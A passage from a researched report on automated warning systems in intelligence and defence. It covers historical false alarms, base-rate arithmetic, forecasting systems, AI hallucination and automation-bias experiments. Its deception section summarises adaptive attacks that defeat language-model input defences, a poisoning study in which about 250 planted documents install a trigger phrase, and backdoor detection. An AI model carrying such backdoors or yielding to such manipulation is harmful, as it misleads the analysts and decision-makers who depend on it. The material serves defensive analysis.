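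### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors. If the missiles were real, Soviet leaders had only minutes to decide whether to launch their own.

Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and suspected the new computers, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

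The incident became public only in 1998, through the memoirs of the general who had commanded Soviet missile defence. The account so rests mainly on people's memories years later, which are weaker evidence than an accident investigation. It is also unclear what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But the incident came at a tense time, shortly before a NATO exercise that some Soviet leaders feared was cover for a surprise attack.

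Petrov could question the alarm without first finding the fault because he knew how a nuclear war was likely to start. Moscow could have asked Washington over their hotline, but as Scharre points out, US officials would deny having launched missiles whether they had or not. This kind of warning has to be checked against a separate source that the adversary does not control.

American officers had such a source in 1979, when someone left a training tape in a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The tape made it look as if a Soviet attack had begun, but early-warning radars showed no missiles. The next year a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Commanders told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was about to tell President Carter when NORAD realised the mistake.

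In all these cases a short review caught the false alarm, which counts against the bleakest reading of Weinbaum's scenario. But no attack was under way, so the cases don't show that the same review would have left time to respond to a real one. The sample is also biased toward false alarms that were caught, because an uncaught nuclear false alarm might have left fewer people alive to study it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

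The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects with radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computers' classifications as icons on a screen. On the night of 22 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet that was coming in to land in Kuwait, killing both men on board.

The British inquiry reconstructed what the Patriot crew had seen, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). An icon showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at the crew. The battery sent a coded signal requesting identification and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight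 path changed.

The inquiry named eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that every coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

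American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. This is compatible with the findings of the British inquiry, which agreed that the crew had followed the rules but criticised the rules themselves.

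After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April one battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. He had either forgotten or never known that, because the battery was in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. When Scharre was writing, Army investigators still did not know why it had struck that aircraft.

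People in the Army already knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of tests had shown the problem, but the operators' training never covered it. The designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, with little thought about whether people could do it. Hawley therefore traces the crews' excessive trust in the system to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

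According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened.

Testers had already found the failure, so the kind of official Weinbaum wanted would have helped only by making sure the findings reached the crews or by keeping the system out of use until engineers fixed it.

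The Defense Science Board (2005) blamed much of the problem on a mismatch between the system and the war. The Patriot ran largely on automatic, with operators who trusted its software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq it dealt with only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The Board also criticised the identification signals, which had failed in many exercises without anyone fixing them, and the poor sharing of information between air defence systems.

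The Patriot's error rate depends on the denominator. US units fired at eleven targets, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. That is about one aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. The second figure would reassure a pilot, but the first is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to believe the icon, or to an analyst who receives an alarm from a screening program.

### The market crash of May 2010

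The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened in financial markets, not in a warning system. At about 2.32 in the afternoon, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the prices of large US companies' shares and were together worth more than $4 billion. The firm used a program, though it could have sold them by hand or through a broker. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold an amount each minute equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of the price. So when other traders' programs bought and sold more, it sold faster, even though the price was falling.

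In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner who regulates futures trading, says the market was already nervous about bad economic news from Europe. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other markets within minutes, and the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost nearly 10 per cent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, according to the official report quoted by Drum (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm's program kept running until 2:51 while prices rose. The program was therefore dangerous mainly in combination with an unsettled market and other programs, and testing it alone might not have revealed the danger.

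That September, the regulators' staff published CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which blamed the large sale and its effect on other trading programs. Press reports at the time said the inquiry had found no market manipulation. In 2015, however, US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulation, and the head of enforcement at one of the regulators said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. The deception in Weinbaum's trading example may therefore have played a part, but experts still disagreed about the causes five years after the crash.

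The five-second halt is encouraging because it was far too short for people to work out what had happened. Regulators later introduced more automatic halts, and on one day in August 2015 markets triggered over 1,000 of them. This suggests that sudden falls remain common, though the halts may be containing them. Scharre notes that no referee can call a halt in a war. An intelligence agency can pause its own alerts, but doing so does not stop the adversary's forces from moving.

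### How far the cases apply to analysis

The machines in these accidents mostly followed fixed rules, which made some of their mistakes easier to explain afterwards. The Tornado inquiry, for example, could identify criteria that were too broad. The classifiers that JASON studied have no such rules, and neither do language models, so engineers might take longer to find and correct a fault. But a classifier that had learned from enough examples might have told a Tornado from a missile. The accidents don't show which effect is larger.

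These cases also come from a list of failures. Inquiries examine what went wrong, so the cases show how such accidents happen but not how often. The Patriot is the exception because its successes are also on record.

People also make similar mistakes largely on their own. During the same war, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one, fired on it and destroyed its radar. At NORAD, a person left the training tape in the computer. When ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots while the aircraft was still flying normally. They misunderstood what it was doing, stalled it and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. That accident supports the Defense Science Board's 2016 warning about people having to take over suddenly from automation more than it supports Weinbaum's fear of speed.

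A human in the loop does not guarantee a real review either. The crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch and did so, but they lacked the reason Petrov had to doubt the machine. A longer delay would probably have saved the aircraft, but having the missing codes or a working link to headquarters might also have saved it.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also be dangerous. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and no Iraqi ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that took ten minutes over each decision could not have done this. In 1973, CIA analysts were still waiting for clearer signs when the war began.

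Whether to wait for review depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and how much harm each mistake would do. In the earlier example, the system that screens troop movements produces two true alarms a year and about a hundred false ones. Reviewing every alarm would delay the response to two real attacks a year, while acting immediately would mean responding to about a hundred that aren't coming. If the reviews are accurate, waiting is better unless a late response to a real attack does more than about fifty times as much harm as a response to a false alarm.

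That condition is easy to meet for a minor precaution, such as telling an embassy to lock its gates, so the agency should send the alert at once. It is much harder to meet for a military strike, because a strike ordered on a false alarm could itself start a war. The same alarm can therefore justify an immediate precaution while an analyst checks whether anything more is needed.

Very short reviews may achieve little. Scharre favours teams of people and machines, modelled on a form of chess in which a person and a computer choose moves together. But he acknowledges in a footnote that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds, the person adds nothing to the computer's play and may make it worse.

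He finds a more practical division of work in C-RAM, a US system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the airspace around them as off limits. Before each shot, an operator confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The operator can do this in the time available because the question is narrow. A warning that a foreign government intends to attack is much harder to reduce to a question an analyst can answer in a minute.

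## Tests of the systems: false alarms, invented facts and deception

Investigators study accidents one at a time, so their reports seldom show how often a machine is wrong. Testers can measure this by running a system on cases whose outcomes they know or will soon learn, and counting the mistakes it makes without an analyst to catch them. The results are easy to misread when the system is looking for something rare, such as preparations for an attack.

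### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a hostile country prepares an attack on one day in 1,000. A warning system catches 90 per cent of those days and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the rest. Over 10,000 days, the country prepares an attack on ten, and the system catches nine of them. It also raises about 200 false alarms on the other 9,990 days. Nine of the 209 alarms, or about 4 per cent, are real.

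Suppose an analyst then checks each alarm against evidence that the system did not use, and passes on 80 per cent of the real alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones. On average that leaves 7.2 real alarms and 20 false ones, so about 26 per cent of the alarms she passes on are real, six times the share before the check. But she also rejects some real alarms, so the agency now misses nearly three in ten days of preparation, compared with one in ten for the system alone.

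The gain depends on the analyst judging each alarm for herself. If she always accepts the machine's result, she passes on all 209 alarms and the share of real ones stays at 4 per cent. If she accepts it half the time and judges for herself the other half, she passes on 90 per cent of the real alarms and 55 per cent of the false ones, and only 7 per cent of the alarms she passes on are real.

| Stage | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
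|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| After an independent check | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
| After a check that copies the machine half the time | 8.1 | 110 | 7% |
| After a check that always copies the machine | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The arithmetic is the same whether a checker defers to the machine because she is busy or because it is usually right. Even an analyst who thinks for herself may not be an independent check on the machine, since the same misleading photograph can cause both to make an error.

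The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the hostile country prepares an attack. If it does so on one day in 100, the same system without any check is right in 31 per cent of its alarms. Officials who learned to ignore the system in quiet years would then be ignoring a much more reliable source than they supposed. The share can't be calculated for a kind of attack that has never happened, because nobody knows the base rate.

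### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, faced this problem when it looked for Al-Qaeda's couriers among Pakistan's phone users. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012 that leaked three years later, describes the experiment. The software searched some 55 million phones for those that resembled the phones of known couriers. It compared about 80 features of how people travelled and used their phones, but did not analyse what they said.

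The NSA had only seven known couriers. Its staff held back each one in turn, trained the model on the other six, and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 random Pakistani phones, whose users they assumed were innocent. A simple method that looked for phones close to the couriers' average wrongly flagged at least 20 per cent of the random phones when set to find half of the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent. The staff then added phone numbers from NSA reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or eight phones in 100,000.

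In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published a critical analysis of the slides, which other outlets then reported. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeats the analysis's central calculation that a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent among 55 million people would flag about 99,000 innocent people. The lower rate of 0.008 per cent would flag 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a figure invented for illustration, the model would find 500 of them. About one flagged person in 200 would then be a courier at the higher false alarm rate, and about one in ten at the lower.

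The critics also doubted the rates. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the data scientist Patrick Ball objects that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that any test on the records used for training would be worthless. Holding back each courier in turn answers the second objection, at least for the original seven, but not the first, because a setting that finds half of seven people might find a quarter or three quarters of couriers in general. The staff had also chosen the extra phone numbers partly for their owners' "interesting" travel patterns, so the model may have learned the staff's idea of a courier.

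However, the figure of 99,000 would apply only if the NSA flagged everyone above the threshold. The slides focus on the 500 highest-scoring phones, a list that analysts could review by hand. The NSA was already targeting 21 of them, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one such phone on average. Its staff took this as a sign that they were on the right track, but it shows only that the model's results matched the agency's existing suspicions, some of which could have been wrong.

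Among phones on the slides that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept (2015) reported that the slides labelled him a member of Al-Qaeda and gave him a terrorist watch-list number. He had interviewed several of the group's leaders, including Osama bin Laden. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) pointed to The Intercept's finding that the evidence appeared to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources. The model may have measured his movements accurately, since a reporter who meets militants can travel much as a courier does. If he was put on the watch list because of the same contacts, his listing would reflect the same mistake and could not independently confirm the model's result, even though it would appear to.

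How the agency used the scores is unknown. Popular Science notes that the slides were several years old by 2016 and that the NSA might since have refined or dropped the method. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the software alone chose targets for drone strikes, and more likely that analysts and commanders used its results as one source among several. The article finds no legal difference in principle between such a score and an informant's tip, since both can be wrong and the question is how much weight people give them. Its concern is that the United States put far more effort into identifying targets than into verifying that someone was a civilian.

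### How forecasts of unrest scored

Systems that forecast political unrest were better tested than SKYNET, because events soon showed whether their forecasts were right. EMBERS, which universities and companies built for the Open Source Indicators programme, was the most thoroughly scored. It read news, blogs, tweets and economic data from ten Latin American countries and, from November 2012, emailed its warnings to the sponsor without human approval. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that each protest warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, its reason and a probability.

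MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, scored the warnings. Its analysts compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers, and a warning could earn up to one point each for the date, place, group and kind of protest. They paired warnings with protests in the way that gave the highest total score. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports the results after three years. Precision, the share of warnings that matched a protest, was 87 per cent, and recall, the share of protests that a warning matched, was 79 per cent. The sponsor's target for both was 80 per cent. The average match scored 3.4 points out of four, against a target of 3.5.

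The precision of 87 per cent is far higher than the 4 per cent in the worked example, but the listed countries had hundreds of protests a month, so false alarms were unlikely to outnumber true ones. A fairer comparison is with a simple model that projects recent patterns forward. EMBERS made almost twice as many perfect forecasts as that model in 2013, so it was doing more than repeating recent patterns.

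The scorers measured the average lead time of almost ten days from the warning to the day newspapers reported the protest, so a warning could count even if it went out after the protest, provided no newspaper had reported it yet. This is a reasonable way to test whether a system "beats the news", but an embassy that wants to close its gates in time needs to know how long before the protest the warning arrived.

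EMBERS did best when people announced their plans. During the large Brazilian protests of June 2013, about 68 per cent of its warnings came from the part of the system that searches for calls to protest. It forecast the growth and spread of the protests but missed their beginning. In March 2015 it badly underestimated another wave of protests in Brazil, this time of about a million people. Its engineers had recently installed a new tool for reading dates, and translating the Spanish rules had not been enough to adapt it to Portuguese. In Mexico it missed a spike in protests on 1 December 2014, possibly because people on Twitter wrote the date as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognise. JASON had expected this kind of failure, where a system works until the language or the data change slightly.

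Muthiah and colleagues sort events by whether their cause and timing are known beforehand. They think planned and recurring protests can be forecast, and hope for progress with those that break out suddenly over an old grievance. They doubt that any such system can forecast the start of an event whose cause and timing are both unknown, such as the rise of Islamic State. A surprise attack differs from all these protests in an important way, because its planners need their followers to know the date but try to keep it from everyone else.

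ICEWS, the Pentagon's system, was designed to forecast rarer events. Its budget for 2007 to 2011 was $40 million, according to Parus Analytics, and its first goal was to forecast instability in Asia six to 24 months ahead with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes models that forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crises and international crises in 29 countries, three months ahead. On data withheld from training, the models scored between 0.92 and 0.98 for area under the curve, where random guessing would score 0.5. This measure is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen month with a crisis than to one without.

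Much of that success came from forecasting that existing crises would continue, which is useful for planning but doesn't warn of new ones. When the team forecast insurgencies for the first three months of 2011, it gave the highest probabilities to India and the Philippines, where insurgents had been fighting for years.

The start of a war is much harder to forecast. In Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), members of the ICEWS team tested a conventional academic model on 40 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009. When they counted only probabilities above 50 per cent as forecasts of war, the model caught two of the 40 and raised no false alarms. At a threshold of 10 per cent it caught 15 and raised 245 false alarms, so about 6 per cent of its alarms were real, close to the figure in the worked example. The team's own model, which also used reports of recent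 events, did better at forecasting conflict in general. But of the four civil wars that began in the period held back for testing, it gave only Senegal's a probability as high as one in four. Its probability for Syria peaked at one in ten, and those for Libya and Nigeria were also low.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* examined 25 countries in which crises occupied about 6 per cent of half-month periods, so a model that always forecast calm would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The paper's model was usually right more than 90 per cent of the time, but its precision and recall were too poor for practical use.

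Success stories can leave out false alarms. A manager at Lockheed Martin, the company that ran ICEWS, said in AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest* that the system had warned of a possible political crisis in Paraguay three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. He did not say how often the system had given similar warnings about countries that stayed calm, so we can't tell whether the forecast was skilful or lucky. Criticism of the system needs the same caution. A magazine attacked ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring of 2011, but the project still covered only Asia at the time.

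### AI forecasters in 2026

Unlike EMBERS and ICEWS, the newest AI forecasters run on language models, which read the news, look up how often similar events have happened, and reason from this to a probability. Some use models from several companies to research parts of a question and debate the answer. The forecasters can also explain their reasoning in words.

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced a continuing comparison in which its selected professional forecasters still led the AI systems. It projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters, the people with the best records, on its own changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems finished second and fifth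 among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These results overturn the view, still reasonable a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how its author held that view and changed his mind. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but he is careful about what the results prove. "Level" in the July finding means that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and he compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks the machines' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. One system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question, and he estimates that half an hour of its research would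 take him a week.

This is useful to an intelligence agency because many of its questions resemble those in a tournament, such as whether a government will fall by spring or whether two countries will sign an agreement. Mantic, one of the forecasting companies, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Warning of a surprise attack is different for several reasons.

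A forecasting tournament usually supplies the questions, so someone has already noticed that each event might happen. In intelligence work, often nobody thinks to ask, although in 1973 analysts had the right question and answered it wrongly. Mantic's co-founder says that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions. That might help, but a system that can generate questions about everything will also raise many more false alarms. Tournament forecasters also seldom face an opponent who plants misleading evidence, which an attacker has every reason to do. An agency has secret sources that public forecasters lack, which might give its systems an advantage.

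The usual scores are also poor measures of how well a system predicts rare events. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the worked example, a forecaster who says every day that there is no chance of an attack scores 0.001, which is nearly perfect. The system that catches nine preparations out of ten scores about 0.02 if it treats every alarm as certain, twenty times worse. If it gave each alarm its true probability of 4 per cent, it would score 0.00096, barely better than the forecaster who never warns anyone. Ranking high on average scores therefore doesn't show that a system would catch an attack.

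Officials also want to know what would happen if they acted, such as whether moving a fleet would deter an invasion or provoke one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected gradual improvement, and the institute was preparing a better test.

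### Invented facts

A classifier's false alarm concerns something that exists, such as a photograph or a phone, whereas a language model can describe meetings that never took place and cite reports that don't exist.

Tracing a passage to its source is a basic task for an analyst. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but only 15 of its answers expressed doubt, so an analyst who checked only those 15 would have missed most of the errors.

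The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested summaries of the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, in 20 per cent. Journalists' questions are closer to an analyst's work than trivia questions are. But the assistants were consumer products searching the open web, so the rates may not apply to an agency's system that answers only from a fixed set of documents.

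Some of the misplaced confidence comes from how developers score their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers at OpenAI argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by declining to answer. The company compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older one answered almost every question, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer one declined to answer about half the questions, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count, but an analyst would be far safer using the newer one.

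Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so an agency can't assume that its current model has the same error rate. But Telling the Future reports that the AI forecasters of 2026, among the most capable systems for this kind of work, are still sometimes too sure of their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability.

Checking every sentence of a summary would still not reveal what it left out. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) examines software that chooses which reports each analyst sees, a likely part of any automatic daily briefing. If the software learns from clicks, it will show an analyst more of what she already opens. If she opens reports on Iran's missiles more often than those on its economy, the software offers more on missiles, she opens those too, and she sees less and less about the economy. Because analysts help decide what to collect, the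 agency may then gather less on the economy as well. The article's evidence comes from studies and simulations of commercial software, which don't show how strong the effect would be in an agency. It proposes that people regularly rate samples of the output against the analytic standards that human authors must meet, which would give the software a measure of quality other than clicks. The obstacle is that these ratings would take up skilled people's time.

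### Deception

Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, showed that tricks like the altered panda JASON described can work outside the laboratory, despite the messier conditions there. They altered a real road sign so that people could still read it, then filmed it from a moving car. A classifier misread the sign in about 85 per cent of the frames. The researchers knew the classifier's inner workings, which a foreign army might not, and a satellite is much farther from its target than the car was from the sign.

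Language models can also misread a document written to mislead them, and published defences have performed poorly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against manipulated inputs. Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original tests had measured resistance to known attacks, but an intelligence agency's adversaries will look for new ones. It is safer to assume that some manipulation will succeed and to limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

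Data poisoning, which the Defense Science Board feared in 2016, turned out to need less material than many researchers had assumed. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a test on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt the models at all four sizes, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had expected an attacker to need a certain share of the training data, which would have made the largest models the hardest to corrupt. The corrupted models behaved normally until a prompt contained a particular phrase, and then produced gibberish, so ordinary tests without that phrase would have missed the problem.

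The researchers chose a harmless effect that was easy to measure. They did not show that so few documents could make a model subtly misjudge one country, or that the finding holds for much larger models. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, and later training might remove the effect. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where their data come from, filtering them and testing the finished model for hidden behaviour.

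The last of these was the aim of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2019. Teams built detectors that inspect a trained model for hidden tampering of the kind Weinbaum's intruder does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the detectors on collections of models, about half of which it had tampered with. In the early rounds, on image classifiers, the best detectors distinguished most tampered models from clean ones.

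Tampering is probably much rarer outside the test, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half the models have been tampered with, 90 per cent of its alarms are correct, but if only one in 100 has, about 8 per cent are correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable, because an agency can take a suspect model out of use and examine it for weeks, while a warning of attack doesn't allow that much time.

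An adversary may be able to mislead chatbots by filling the web with false stories, without tampering with the systems themselves. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of their answers. In a test of four chatbots, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent mentioned the network's sites. The paper suggests that chatbots draw on such sites mainly when reliable sources have written little about a subject. The two tests used different questions, which may explain much of the gap, because chatbots have little else to cite on claims that only propagandists discuss.

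Analysts often work on such neglected subjects, so the lower figure may understate the problem for them. Using more sources helps only if the sources are independent. ICEWS drew on some 6,000 news sources partly to dilute state propaganda, but a hundred websites that copy one false story add no more evidence than the first. The software or the analyst has to trace the story to its original source.

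## Experiments on how far people rely on machine advice

An analyst who reads a system's output may catch some of its errors, so an agency cannot tell from the error rate alone how many will reach a decision-maker. Psychologists measure how often people catch such errors by giving them a machine designed to be wrong some of the time. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error in these experiments. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert, such as a warning of a missile that does not exist. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it.

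### The cockpit experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, each of 80 students spent over an hour using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges were always right.

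Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of those six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of them. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the map or gauges would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

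Over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses on average, against 83.7 for those without it. According to the paper's abstract, the students without the aid performed better, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, it would stop being useful once it was wrong on about one event in five, if its errors were still evenly divided between the two kinds and people responded to it in the same way. This estimate also assumes that every mistake does equal harm, but for an intelligence analyst, missing one attack outweighs getting 11 more routine items right.

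Trained pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

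Skitka also asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction discount the contrary evidence or never look at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reports that one engine is on fire while the gauges point to the other. Each version stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. On average the students showed no preference for the computer, and most chose whichever source was more reliable. She inferred that the students in the simulator had failed to check. But reading two percentages on a page is easier than watching gauges while steering, so some of the simulator students may have looked at a gauge without taking it in.

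### Advice on a military decision

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with a national security task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each sample was representative of the country's adults, except in Russia and China, where it represented only city-dwellers.

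Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

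People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and each question had two possible answers, so it would have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If people changed only when the adviser disagreed, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. They changed most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst, but when it was described as still being tested, they followed the AI more than the human. Overall, the description of the testing made little difference, adding less than two percentage points.

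Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how reliance varies with what people know about AI. They measured familiarity by whether people had heard or read about AI, knowledge by two quiz questions, and experience by whether people had programmed or knowingly used AI applications. They then combined the three into a score for background in AI. The table gives their estimates of how often people changed their answers after advice from the AI:

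| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

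The rates in the table can't establish the last part of that account. People with the strongest background changed their answers less often than people with the weakest, which could equally mean they were the most averse to AI. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the rest turned a right answer into a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of such changes were helpful. This is still a correlation, since the experiment didn't assign people their knowledge of AI. There were also very few people at the top of the knowledge scale, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

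The public found the task hard, getting 53 per cent of the practice rounds right on average. This is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Participants who got all five practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice only 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. This difference is mildly encouraging for agencies, whose analysts usually know their subjects.

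Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the comparison group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

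Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they did not test either. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. Controlling for practice scores did not remove the gap, though those scores may not capture everything that made the cadets better at the task. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI tools.

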